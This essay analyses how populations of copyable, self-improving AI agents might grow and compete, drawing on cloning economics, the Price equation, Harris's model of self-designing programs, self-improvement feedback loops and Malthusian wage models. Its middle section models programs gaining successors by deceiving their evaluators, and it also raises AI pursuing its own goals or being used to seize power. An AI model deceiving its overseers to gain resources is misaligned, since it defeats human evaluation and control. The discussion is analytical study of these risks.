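Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions for every one of ours. He uses the example to show how a national security adviser might see the situation, and he doesn't derive the 50 million from his estimate of the number of AI instances. Among his worries are that this country might act on goals of its own, and that a dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power. In the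 second case, the AIs would be numerous, but the dictator or company would make the decisions.

### A market in clones

In Hanson's scenario, uploaded lawyers copy themselves until wages fall to the lowest that any of them would accept. In *Economic Aspects of Human Cloning and Reprogenetics*, the economist Gilles Saint-Paul (2002) modelled a slower market in which the copies are born as babies. He said that he was not advocating it.

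In the model, a person of ability *a* earns *aw* over a lifetime. Anyone can have a clone of equal ability for a price *p*, which goes to the surrogate mother who bears and raises the child, and can later collect a fraction *f* of the clone's earnings. If other investments return *r*, a clone is worth paying for when

$$f\,a\,w \ge p\,(1+r)$$

Someone who profits from one clone will want as many as possible, because DNA, like a file, costs nothing to copy. Competition therefore drives up the price until only cloning people of the highest ability, *a*\*, breaks even, at *p*\* = *f* *a*\**w* / (1 + *r*).

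A surrogate gives up a fraction *b* of her own earnings for each clone, so the women who take the work are those who earn least elsewhere. A market exists only if the lowest ability in the population, *a*ₘᵢₙ, satisfies

$$\frac{a_{\min}}{a^*} < \frac{f}{b\,(1+r)}$$

Suppose investors can collect a tenth of a clone's earnings, surrogates give up a quarter of their own earnings, and other investments double in value over the period. The right-hand side is then 0.1/(0.25 × 2), or 0.2, so cloning begins only if the least able people earn less than a fifth of what the most able earn.

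The number of clones in this market depends on the supply of surrogates, not on how many people at the top are willing to be cloned, since one person's DNA is enough for every clone. Similarly, an AI model can be copied freely, but the hardware to run it is scarce. In the cloning model, competition between investors passes most of the gains to the surrogates. By analogy, if several developers had equally good AI models, much of the profit from copying them might go to the owners of chips and power. A developer whose model had no close rival could keep more of it.

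The long-run result depends on how ordinary families pass on ability. Saint-Paul first assumes that without cloning, each generation would have the same distribution of ability as the one before, which he calls ability invariance. Cloning adds people at the top of the distribution, ordinary reproduction preserves the increase, and the next round of cloning adds more. However rare cloning is, the whole population eventually reaches the highest level of ability. Cloning then stops, because no one would earn more as a surrogate than in another job. The population also reaches the highest level, but more slowly, if cloning is used only by couples who would rather raise a copy of the abler partner than a child of both.

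In the model, two castes form if less able people have more children. Saint-Paul supports this assumption with American birth rates from 1995, which were 91 per thousand among women with family incomes below $10,000 and 53 among those with more than $75,000. This is weak support, because income is a poor measure of inherited ability. Without cloning, the model's population would converge on the lowest ability level. Cloning makes it converge on both the lowest and the highest, with people at the bottom bearing the clones of those at the top. The people in between disappear because they have smaller families than those at the bottom and nobody pays to clone them.

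If ordinary reproduction keeps producing people of other abilities, through mutation or new combinations of genes, the population may not consist purely of the single type or the two castes. If there is no mutation and fertility doesn't vary with ability, genes that prevent a person from reaching the top level still disappear eventually, as long as some cloning continues.

Saint-Paul expects *f* to be small for human clones, because a clone with ordinary civil rights owes nothing to whoever paid for its creation. One way around this that he considers is for a firm to charge a clone to find out whose clone it is. An AI company doesn't have this problem, because it can keep whatever its instances earn. Saint-Paul says that if clones were patentable products, the market would produce large numbers of them.

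But even then, some copies would be worth little. A publisher can reprint a top economist's book cheaply, so there may be less reason to clone the economist than to clone a surgeon, who has to be present at every operation. Once one instance has written a useful program, a million others don't need to write it again. When contestants compete for a fixed prize, another copy of the best one only divides the chances of winning. And if people have different talents, the model ends with a best type in each occupation rather than one type that does everything. For AI, this would mean a few dominant AI models, each doing the largest share of the work in its own field.

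### Groups with large families

Saint-Paul's two castes persist only if the people with the highest birth rates keep having large families. Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, expected something like this in *The Next Million Years* (1952), where he argued that contraception would hold down the human population only for a while. A desire for sex was enough to produce children when people could not control births, but once they can, those who want children for their own sake will have more of them. If their children inherit that wish, it should spread until the population grows again.

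The Hutterites, whom Hanson and Bostrom use as an example, show how such growth can slow down. Their population in North America grew from about 440 in 1880 to about 8,500 in 1950, doubling roughly every sixteen years. At that rate there would have been about 165,000 by 2020. The actual number was closer to 50,000, largely because Hutterite women began having far fewer children.

The Amish have kept growing for longer. There were around 5,000 of them in 1900 and there are about 400,000 today, a doubling about every twenty years. If they kept growing by 3.5 per cent a year while the rest of the United States grew by 0.5 per cent, the two populations would be equal in about 230 years. There would then be about a billion Amish, so these growth rates would presumably have changed before that.

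Growth also depends on how many children stay. If each woman has *n* surviving children and a share *s* of them remain in the group, its numbers multiply by *sn*/2 each generation. With six children and 85 per cent staying, roughly the Amish case, the group multiplies by 2.55. If only half stayed, it would multiply by 1.5. If only a third stayed, it would stop growing, and the other two-thirds would add to the population outside it. But departures could strengthen the group's habit of having large families if the people who leave are mainly those who wanted smaller ones.

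The Amish have so far gained little political power from their numbers. Most leave school at about fourteen, few seek public office and many don't vote. Their separation from the wider society probably helps them keep both large families and their children's loyalty, so a group that gave up this separation to gain influence might grow more slowly. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel also have large families and live largely apart, but by contrast they vote in large numbers, and their parties have joined most governing coalitions of recent decades.

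Digital minds would avoid much of what slows these groups down. A copy has no adolescence during which it might leave the group, although it may change its mind later. Digital minds also couldn't become numerous while staying as marginal to the economy as the Amish, because someone has to pay for the chips and power that every instance needs. If the instances could earn and own money, they could pay for their own growth and become richer as they multiplied, but if a company owned them, much of that wealth would go to the company.

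## What fast improvement adds

Long life and easy copying change how many agents a population has, while improvement also changes what the agents are like. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The selection term is the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by average fitness. The transmission term is the average difference between successors and the agents that made them, weighted by those agents' fitness. A parent that reproduces little therefore contributes little to the transmission term, however different its offspring are, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains.

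Suppose AI instances are scored on caution, such as how reliably they check with someone before deleting files. Ninety per cent score 1 and leave one successor each. The other 10 per cent score 0 and leave two each, perhaps because customers like how quickly they work. A hundred instances then leave 90 cautious successors and 20 incautious ones, so average caution falls from 0.90 to 90/110, or 0.82. The equation gives the same answer. Average fitness is 1.1, the covariance is 0.9 − (1.1 × 0.9) = −0.09, and dividing the covariance by 1.1 gives a fall of 0.08. Now suppose the successors' designer adds 0.10 to every score. The transmission term is +0.10, and the average ends at 0.92, higher than it started, although selection worked against caution.

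If selection and redesign both happen in every generation, selection has the larger effect at first. Average caution drops to a low of 0.72 in the fifth generation, then recovers and passes 1 in the tenth. Selection depends on differences between agents, and it reduces those differences over time. By the tenth generation, more than 99 per cent of the instances descend from the incautious type, so selection has little further effect, while redesign still adds 0.10 each generation. Members of the incautious lineage are by then as cautious as the cautious instances were at the start.

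### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the equation can also be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and if successors have exactly the fitness of their makers, the transmission term is zero. What remains is

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

This is a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection," which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. In the example without redesign, the variance is 0.09 and average fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.18. It keeps rising until nearly every instance leaves two successors.

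*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) notes that Fisher's theorem holds exactly only under a very restricted set of assumptions, although Fisher believed it was exact and general. With mutation, for example, the transmission term is no longer zero. In living things this term usually lowers fitness, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it.

The fittest type may not even win. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates this with a model in which fitness forms a smooth peak around the best design and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. If designs vary in *d* dimensions, a population on a peak of height *f*ₘₐₓ eventually multiplies each generation by

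$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2+4}}\right)^{d}$$

Here μ is the size of a typical mutation divided by the width of the peak. Suppose that, in two dimensions, one peak has height 2 and is as wide as a typical mutation, while another is half as high and ten times as wide. The population on the high peak multiplies by 0.76 and the one on the low peak by 0.90, so the less fit design takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed it. Similarly, among agents that design their successors, a design whose successors reliably turn out well could beat a better design whose successors are erratic.

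### Learning shared between copies

AI systems can be deliberately redesigned, and they can also pass on what they learn, which most animals can do only slowly or not at all.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often compared digital and biological learning. A person's knowledge depends on the strengths of the connections in their brain, and those strengths would be useless in a brain with different wiring. A teacher therefore has to put the knowledge into words, and the pupil has to learn it again. Copies of a neural network all have the same connections, so they can study different data and then average the changes to their connection strengths. Each copy then benefits from what all of them studied. If a thousand copies each read for a day, each might gain close to a thousand days of reading. Developers already train large models in roughly this way, by splitting the data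 between many chips.

Instances today mostly don't do this. Their connection strengths usually stay fixed after release, so an instance that learns a customer's filing system forgets it when the job ends, unless someone saves notes or the developer uses the record to train the next version. Averaging also works only between copies that are still nearly the same. A model with a different structure has to learn from another model's outputs, which is closer to how a pupil learns from a teacher, although a model can read millions of pages of output.

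When instances share what they learn, selection between them matters less. A useful skill can reach every instance even if the instance that discovered it leaves no extra successors. Instances that all know the same things also differ too little for selection to favour one over another. Competition would then be mainly between models, or between the companies that own them.

### Harris's tree of designs

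We can't use Fisher's theorem to work out whether populations that redesign themselves become fitter, because it assumes there is no redesign. Harris therefore built a model in which programs design their own successors. The model is early and very simplified, but it gives exact conditions for results that people often take for granted.

Each program *m* has a probability *Q*ₙₘ of designing program *n* as its successor. People decide how much computing power to give to a program's successors, and this sets its fitness *f*ₘ. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, then

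$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

Harris assumes that a population of self-designing programs never returns to an earlier design, whereas a biological population with a limited number of gene combinations can return to one it had before. The number of possible programs is practically infinite, so the possible designs form a tree that branches forever, and the population only moves forward along it.

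Average fitness can fall on such a tree. In the simplest case, each program has only one possible successor, which is a little less fit than its maker. Selection then has no variation to work on, and fitness can sink towards zero. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design something worse than itself, but suggests that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success.

So a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Harris replaces it with the lineage exponent. Let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the number of descendants that one copy of program *n* has after *s* generations. The lineage exponent, when the limit exists, is

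$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

or the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the very long run. For example, suppose program A leaves four successors, each of which can only replace itself. Program B leaves one successor, but from then on every program in its line leaves two. After three generations, each lineage has four members. After ten, A's still has four and B's has 512. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, although A began with four times B's fitness. The *E. coli* lineages that started out behind and won are a living example of this kind of reversal.

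A program's lineage exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's descendants include all of the program's own. Branches with lower exponents shrink to a negligible share of the population. If the exponents exist and a single program in each generation has the highest one, everything in the far future will descend from that program. That is about as dominant as a lineage can be, but nobody could identify the winner from present growth rates, because the exponent depends on designs that no one has made yet.

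Harris needs a further condition, which he calls η-locking, to prove that fitness reaches its maximum. Every program must have at least some fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only locked copies. Harris proves that if there is also an upper limit *f*\* on the fitness that programs can reach, average fitness converges to that limit.

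We can see why with η = 0.1 and *f*\* = 2. We can divide the population into locked programs with fitness above a level just under the limit, such as 1.9, and all the rest. At some point the process reaches a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95, and locked copies of it multiply by 1.95 per generation from then on. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9, and an unlocked program with higher fitness loses at least a tenth of its successors to the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest. The locked group's share therefore tends to 100 per cent, and the same argument works for any level closer to 2.

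Locked copies never improve, so the population ends up almost entirely made up of programs that have stopped redesigning themselves, although newer locked copies may keep replacing older ones. A weaker condition is that every program has at least a chance η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Average fitness can then keep rising and falling, and its long-run geometric mean is only guaranteed to be at least η*f*\*, which is 0.2 with the same numbers. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep appearing even with locking.

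Harris then asks what happens if some of a program's fitness comes from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that fitness is the sum of one part from real capability and another from deception, and that programs inherit the two independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. If capability can earn a program up to 1.5 successors and deception up to another 0.5, the most capable honest program leaves 1.5 successors, while an equally capable program that is also as deceptive as possible leaves 2. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive program's descendants outnumber the honest one's by about 18 to 1 after ten generations.

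Much of this depends on adding the two parts together. If evaluators often caught deceptive programs and refused to run their successors, deception would reduce the fitness of the programs they caught, and selection would favour either honesty or deception good enough to escape notice. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgment. Programs might still evolve tricks for scoring well without doing the task properly, but they would not be rewarded for fooling people.

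Programs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions, or adjust to what people or other programs do. They also can't combine their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. A useful skill can spread only if the program that has it leaves more descendants, so the model poorly describes instances that learn from one another. With sharing, a lineage with a low exponent could acquire skills it lacked from other lineages.

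Programs in the model also have no preferences about what they design. An AI with goals of its own might, and *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that this makes explosive self-improvement less likely than people commonly assume. Like human developers, an AI that could build a more capable successor would have no reliable way to make that successor share its goals. It might prefer to make exact copies of itself, which would be much like locking. But this restraint has the same weakness as the Immortal Imperium's. An AI that took the risk and found a fitter design would leave more successors than the careful ones, whether or not those successors shared its goals. Some improvements, such as software that runs the same model faster, may also be safe enough that even a careful AI might make them.

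### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index" measuring how much of its research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or collaborates, which means doing large parts of a task under a person's close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

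Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but nobody outside the company has an equivalent figure for comparison.

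The share of work that AI leads is also different from how much faster the work goes. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of a job by a factor *s* and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs running on several processors. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and changed nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is crude, because the index may not match hours of work and Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. Still, it makes Anthropic's failure to find a sustained twofold speed-up in its overall progress less surprising. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same effect at Anthropic, where Claude now produces so much code that human review is the slow step.

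A constant speed-up would also be much less dramatic than a loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or more chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

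Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient in the long run when research effort rises by 1 per cent. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the training computation. Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at 1. The second number, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third, *k*, is the rate at which that score rises as algorithms become more efficient. It is about 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

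With these values, *u* has to be more than about 0.15 for the acceleration to continue. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 per cent. That makes algorithms another 1 per cent more efficient, which is just enough to sustain the loop. With a smaller *u*, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration dies out.

Nobody has measured *u* directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues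 think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Total research effort should also rise by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs computing power for experiments as well.

However, an average over the whole period may hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. On a test of research decisions, the best Claude model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 per cent estimate is best read as evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average from early 2025 to mid-2026.

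Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the computation, perfecting one at most doubles the efficiency of the whole. AI may also get better at work that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and speeding up code, without getting much better at most paid work. A population that improved this way might dominate a few fields and fall behind in others.

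The loop also takes time to go round. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes it with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

An improvement in AI raises later research productivity by *a*, but only a fraction χ of this gain survives testing and makes it into the next system. Research also gets harder at a rate σ. Suppose *a* is 3 and σ is 2. If half of the gain survives, ℛ is 0.75 and improvements fade from one development cycle to the next. If 90 per cent survives, ℛ is 1.35 and they build up. In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing ℛ, so we can't tell from fast progress alone whether the loop sustains itself.

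When ℛ is above 1 and research is very fast, the gains grow at a rate of at most ln ℛ/τ, where τ is the time from one improvement to its effect on the next. If ℛ is 2 and τ is six months, the gains double every six months at best, however many agents are at work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that capabilities can't approach infinity in finite time unless this delay rapidly approaches zero. Software can copy itself in minutes, but developers still need weeks or months to train and test a large new model. A population of AI agents may therefore reproduce far faster than it improves.

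### How long a lead lasts

An improvement gives a population a lasting advantage only if rivals can't get it too. AI companies watch each other's products, read the same papers, use much of the same software and hire each other's staff. Some also release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can run and modify the models.

The lag between the best closed models and these open-weight models roughly indicates how quickly improvements spread. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in late 2024 and at an average of about three months in October 2025. The estimates used different methods and are now old for this field, so the apparent fall may not be a trend. The lag also excludes rivals with their own closed models, who may be closer behind.

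Suppose better software triples the number of instances that a chip can run each year, and that a rival with the same hardware copies every advance three months later. The leader then always runs 3^0.25, or about 1.3, times as many instances as the rival, which gives it 57 per cent of their combined total. If the lag were a year, the leader would have 75 per cent. Its share stays constant in both cases, because copying removes the difference in growth rates that would let one group swamp the other.

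Faster improvement would make the same lead matter more. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of threefold, a three-month lead would make the leader 1.8 times as efficient as its rival, and a one-year lead would make it ten times as efficient. Burtsev simulates the move from AGI, which he treats as broad competence across a set of important tasks, to much better systems. Using values he chose for illustration, he finds that the move takes 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. In the fastest case, a rival a year behind would still be short of AGI when the leader finished, while one three months behind would be partway from AGI to the better systems.

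Sharing can also strengthen the loop. In Burtsev's model, developers can together have a reproduction number above 1 even when each alone is below it. Suppose that each improvement at either of two similar developers leads on average to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so together they can sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of developers takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to the more advanced systems, while a group of closed laboratories takes 6.1, even though the open network has 20 per cent less research effort. Fast improvement might therefore depend on sharing, which also stops any one developer from keeping the improvements to itself.

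If every company copies the best model's methods, those methods will become dominant no matter which company does best, much as farming spread to foragers. The company that invented them gains most if it can turn its temporary lead into something rivals can't copy. A company with a lead of only three months might use the extra income to buy chips and power stations, which it would still own after rivals had caught up with its software.

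## Who survives when resources run short

A company that spends its profits on chips and power stations is betting that they will stay scarce. Over the next few years, whether they do depends on how quickly people can build more. In the long run, some resource has to stay scarce, because no supply can keep pace with a population that grows by a fixed percentage every year.

Bostrom's example of a civilisation expanding at the speed of light shows that even space could not sustain exponential population growth indefinitely. After *t* years, the volume the civilisation can reach is proportional to *t*³. That volume grows by roughly 300/*t* per cent a year, or 3 per cent in year 100 and 1 per cent in year 300. A population growing by 1 per cent a year therefore grows faster than its territory after three centuries, and one that doubles every year does so within five years. Between year 100 and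 year 10,000, the territory expands a millionfold, while the population growing by 1 per cent a year would multiply by more than 10⁴².

Better technology can make the same resources go further, but not forever. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and Barnett (2025) calculates in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years.

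A population is in a Malthusian condition when it has grown until average income only just covers the cost of staying alive, or of staying switched on. The term comes from Thomas Malthus, who described the condition in 1798. Rich countries have escaped it for two centuries because output grew faster than population. Bostrom attributes this partly to slow human reproduction and partly to people wanting fewer children than they could support. Neither would hold back uploads that copied themselves freely, and he thinks a government that guaranteed them all an income would very quickly go bankrupt. Assadi suggests that the modern era may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods.

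### The least that each can live on

In the 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in tubes with a regular ration of bacteria. Each species did well alone, but when he put them together, *P. aurelia* drove out *P. caudatum*. Ecologists generalized results like this into the principle of competitive exclusion, under which two species that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely.

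The principle doesn't tell us which species will survive. The ecologist David Tilman supplied a rule for this, which he set out in *Resource Competition and Community Structure* (1982). Suppose a type grows at the rate

$$\frac{\mu R}{K+R} - m$$

where *R* is the amount of the resource available, μ is the type's fastest possible growth rate, *K* is the amount of resource at which it grows at half that speed, and *m* is the rate at which it loses members. Growth and losses balance when the resource is at

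$$R^* = \frac{K\,m}{\mu - m}$$

As a type multiplies, it uses up the resource until only its *R*\* is left. Any rival with a higher *R*\* then loses members faster than it can replace them. The type that can persist on the least therefore wins, whether or not it breeds fastest when the resource is plentiful.

Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested this in 1980 with two bacteria that both needed the amino acid tryptophan. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* could grow at up to 0.91 per hour and *E. coli* at up to 0.81. But *Pseudomonas* needed 0.31 milligrams of tryptophan per litre to grow at half its maximum rate, and *E. coli* needed only 0.003. Fresh medium flowed in slowly, washing out 6 per cent of the cells every hour. At that rate, the formula gives an *R*\* about 90 times higher for *Pseudomonas*. *Pseudomonas* would have grown faster than *E. coli* in a medium with more than about 2.5 milligrams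 of tryptophan per litre, but the medium they used had far less, and *E. coli* took over.

So the three-trait argument may be wrong about which agents win once resources run short. The agents that copy themselves fastest spread the most while resources are plentiful, but when resources become scarce, the ones that need the least survive. Among digital minds, a small model that does simple work on very little electricity might outlast a brilliant one that needs a rack of chips, unless the brilliant one earns enough extra to pay for the rack.

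People appear to be at a disadvantage against software because they need more land per worker. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm that size might produce 20 kilowatts on average, enough for more than a dozen H100 chips with their servers and cooling. If Karnofsky is right about how much computation a human-level worker would take, each chip could run ten such workers, so the land that feeds one person could support more than a hundred AI workers.

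But solar panels also work in deserts where nobody can grow wheat, and this kind of difference allows competitors to coexist. Gause found that *P. caudatum* could live alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, because one fed mostly on bacteria floating in the tube and the other on yeast at the bottom. Tilman found that two species of algae could coexist when one was short of phosphate and the other of silicate. In general, for two types to coexist, each must hold back its own growth more than its rival's. In a steady environment, the number of surviving types cannot exceed the number of limiting resources.

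The environment may change. Weeds that always lose to other plants on established ground survive by reaching freshly cleared ground first, and a fast-copying program might likewise survive by reaching each new data centre first.

Tilman's rule also assumes a common pool of resources. If a type can fence off its share, its rivals' ability to live on less doesn't affect it.

### Farmers, Neanderthals and marsupials

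Farmers could live on much less land per person than foragers, so Tilman's rule implies that farmers would outcompete them. The evidence that farmers were less healthy comes mostly from skeletons. Jared Diamond reported that at Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up maize farming around AD 1150, bone lesions from infection tripled and life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

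The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued in 1992 that such figures are easy to misread. Lesions take time to form, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. A growing population also has more children and buries more of them, so its average age at death can fall even if nobody's chances of survival get worse. Some of the apparent decline in health could therefore reflect faster reproduction, which we would expect given the farmers' success.

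Farmers also replaced foragers more completely in some places than in others. Ancient DNA suggests that farmers with ancestors from around the Aegean replaced nearly the whole population of Britain after about 4000 BC. Around the eastern Baltic, foragers seem at first to have taken up pottery and other new practices without much mixing with those farmers.

Neanderthals fit the argument more closely, because modern humans were similar to them in size and diet. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that if Neanderthals had a mortality rate only about 2 per cent worse than that of modern humans, they could have died out in about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. A 2 per cent loss once per generation would not even halve their numbers relative to modern humans in that time. For Neanderthals to die out that fast, the disadvantage would have to apply more often, or grow as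 modern humans became more numerous.

Zubrow showed that a small disadvantage could have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct, but he didn't show that they had one. Radiocarbon dates published in 2014 suggest that the two populations overlapped in Europe for between 2,600 and 5,400 years, much longer than in his calculation. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) found that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage, because more of them kept arriving from Africa. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) found that inbreeding and bad luck might have driven such small populations extinct even without competitors. The replacement was also incomplete, since people outside Africa still get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

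In *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that when North and South America joined, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems eliminated nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market.

The exchange of animals between North and South America is weak evidence that slightly better animals always win. Most geologists date the land bridge to about three million years ago, and the exchange took far longer than a few thousand years. Many of South America's native mammals were not marsupials, and its large marsupial-like predators were apparently in decline before the big northern carnivores arrived. Some southern animals, including armadillos, porcupines and opossums, moved north and did well. About half of South America's mammal genera today have northern ancestors, while only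 about a tenth of North America's have southern ones, but biologists still disagree about how much of this imbalance was due to competition.

Moravec thought competition among robot industries would push the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what people could afford, even if no robot attacked anyone. This argument about humans doesn't depend on the marsupial example.

### The wages of copies

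Wages have risen over the past 250 years because workers were scarce. Factories could produce more machines, but not more workers to run them. In *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek credits this scarcity with raising living standards in advanced countries about twentyfold. If a new server can do a worker's job, labour is no longer scarce in this way.

Wages might still rise for a time. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs they are best at and make people more productive at the rest. As computers take over most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh the gain in productivity, and wages then fall along with the price of computers.

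Uploads could push wages down to their own running costs. In the Gizmodo interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson listed what an upload's wage would have to cover: the hardware, a share of the training, and whatever extra it takes to get two uploads to compete for that type of job. Suppose the hardware costs 40 cents an hour and training an upload as a lawyer costs a million dollars. Training adds $200 an hour if a single copy works 5,000 hours, but only a fifth of a cent if 100,000 copies each work that long. The largest family of copies can therefore charge the least, and a human lawyer who has to pay for food and law school would be competing with someone who can live on about 40 cents an hour.

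Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike, as two populations that use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. In the simplest version, output is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}\,(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

where *T* is the supply of land or some other fixed resource, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities. Each population grows when its members get more than their subsistence needs and shrinks when they get less.

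Suppose, for example, that *T* is 1, α is a half, and humans and machines are equally productive. A person needs 0.01 units of output per period to live and a machine needs 0.001. Without machines, the land can support 10,000 people. With machines, the result depends on who owns the land:

| | People | Machines | Human wage, as a share of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 10,000 | 0 | one half |
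| People own all the land | about 27,800 | about 222,000 | one tenth |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 1,000,000 | one twentieth |

In every row, a person's wage is too low to live on. People survive in the top two rows because they also receive rent from the land. If they own all of it and keep their population at 10,000 instead of growing to the limit, each can consume 2.6 times the subsistence amount. No people survive in the bottom row, although the technology is the same.

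Korinek then generalises the model so that machines become steadily more productive. Human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the property, as in the middle row. The second is that machines have no use for the resources people need, which is the economic equivalent of *Paramecium* feeding in different parts of the tube. The third is that machines need something only human labour can produce.

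The economy in the model also doesn't need people as customers, because machines can produce goods that only machines use, such as electricity and replacement parts. Korinek sees technology companies as an early version of this. He told the Darden School of Business, for *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, that they already absorb a growing share of resources to maintain and improve themselves. The analogy is loose, since these companies still sell mostly to people and pay them dividends.

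### What comparative advantage protects

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is based on comparative advantage. The blogger and economist Noah Smith (2024) gives a clear version in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose that a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce only $200 by seeing the same patient. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because the computer can then do the engineering, and together they produce $2,200. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine despite producing only a fifth as much value as the computer would with the same patient.

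This argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will be enough to live on. Suppose an hour of a woman's work replaces 50 cents' worth of computing. An employer who pays her 45 cents saves five cents, and she is better off with 45 cents than with nothing. But if her food and shelter cost $1 for each hour she works, she will starve even though both sides gain from the trade. Working longer won't help much if she already works twelve hours a day.

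Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) shows why pay might end up with a ceiling like this. In the doctor example, computing is too scarce to do both jobs. As the supply grows, AI systems do the engineering and see patients too, much as a large country that trades with a tiny one usually still produces both goods itself. The human doctor then can't charge more for an appointment than it costs to provide one by computer.

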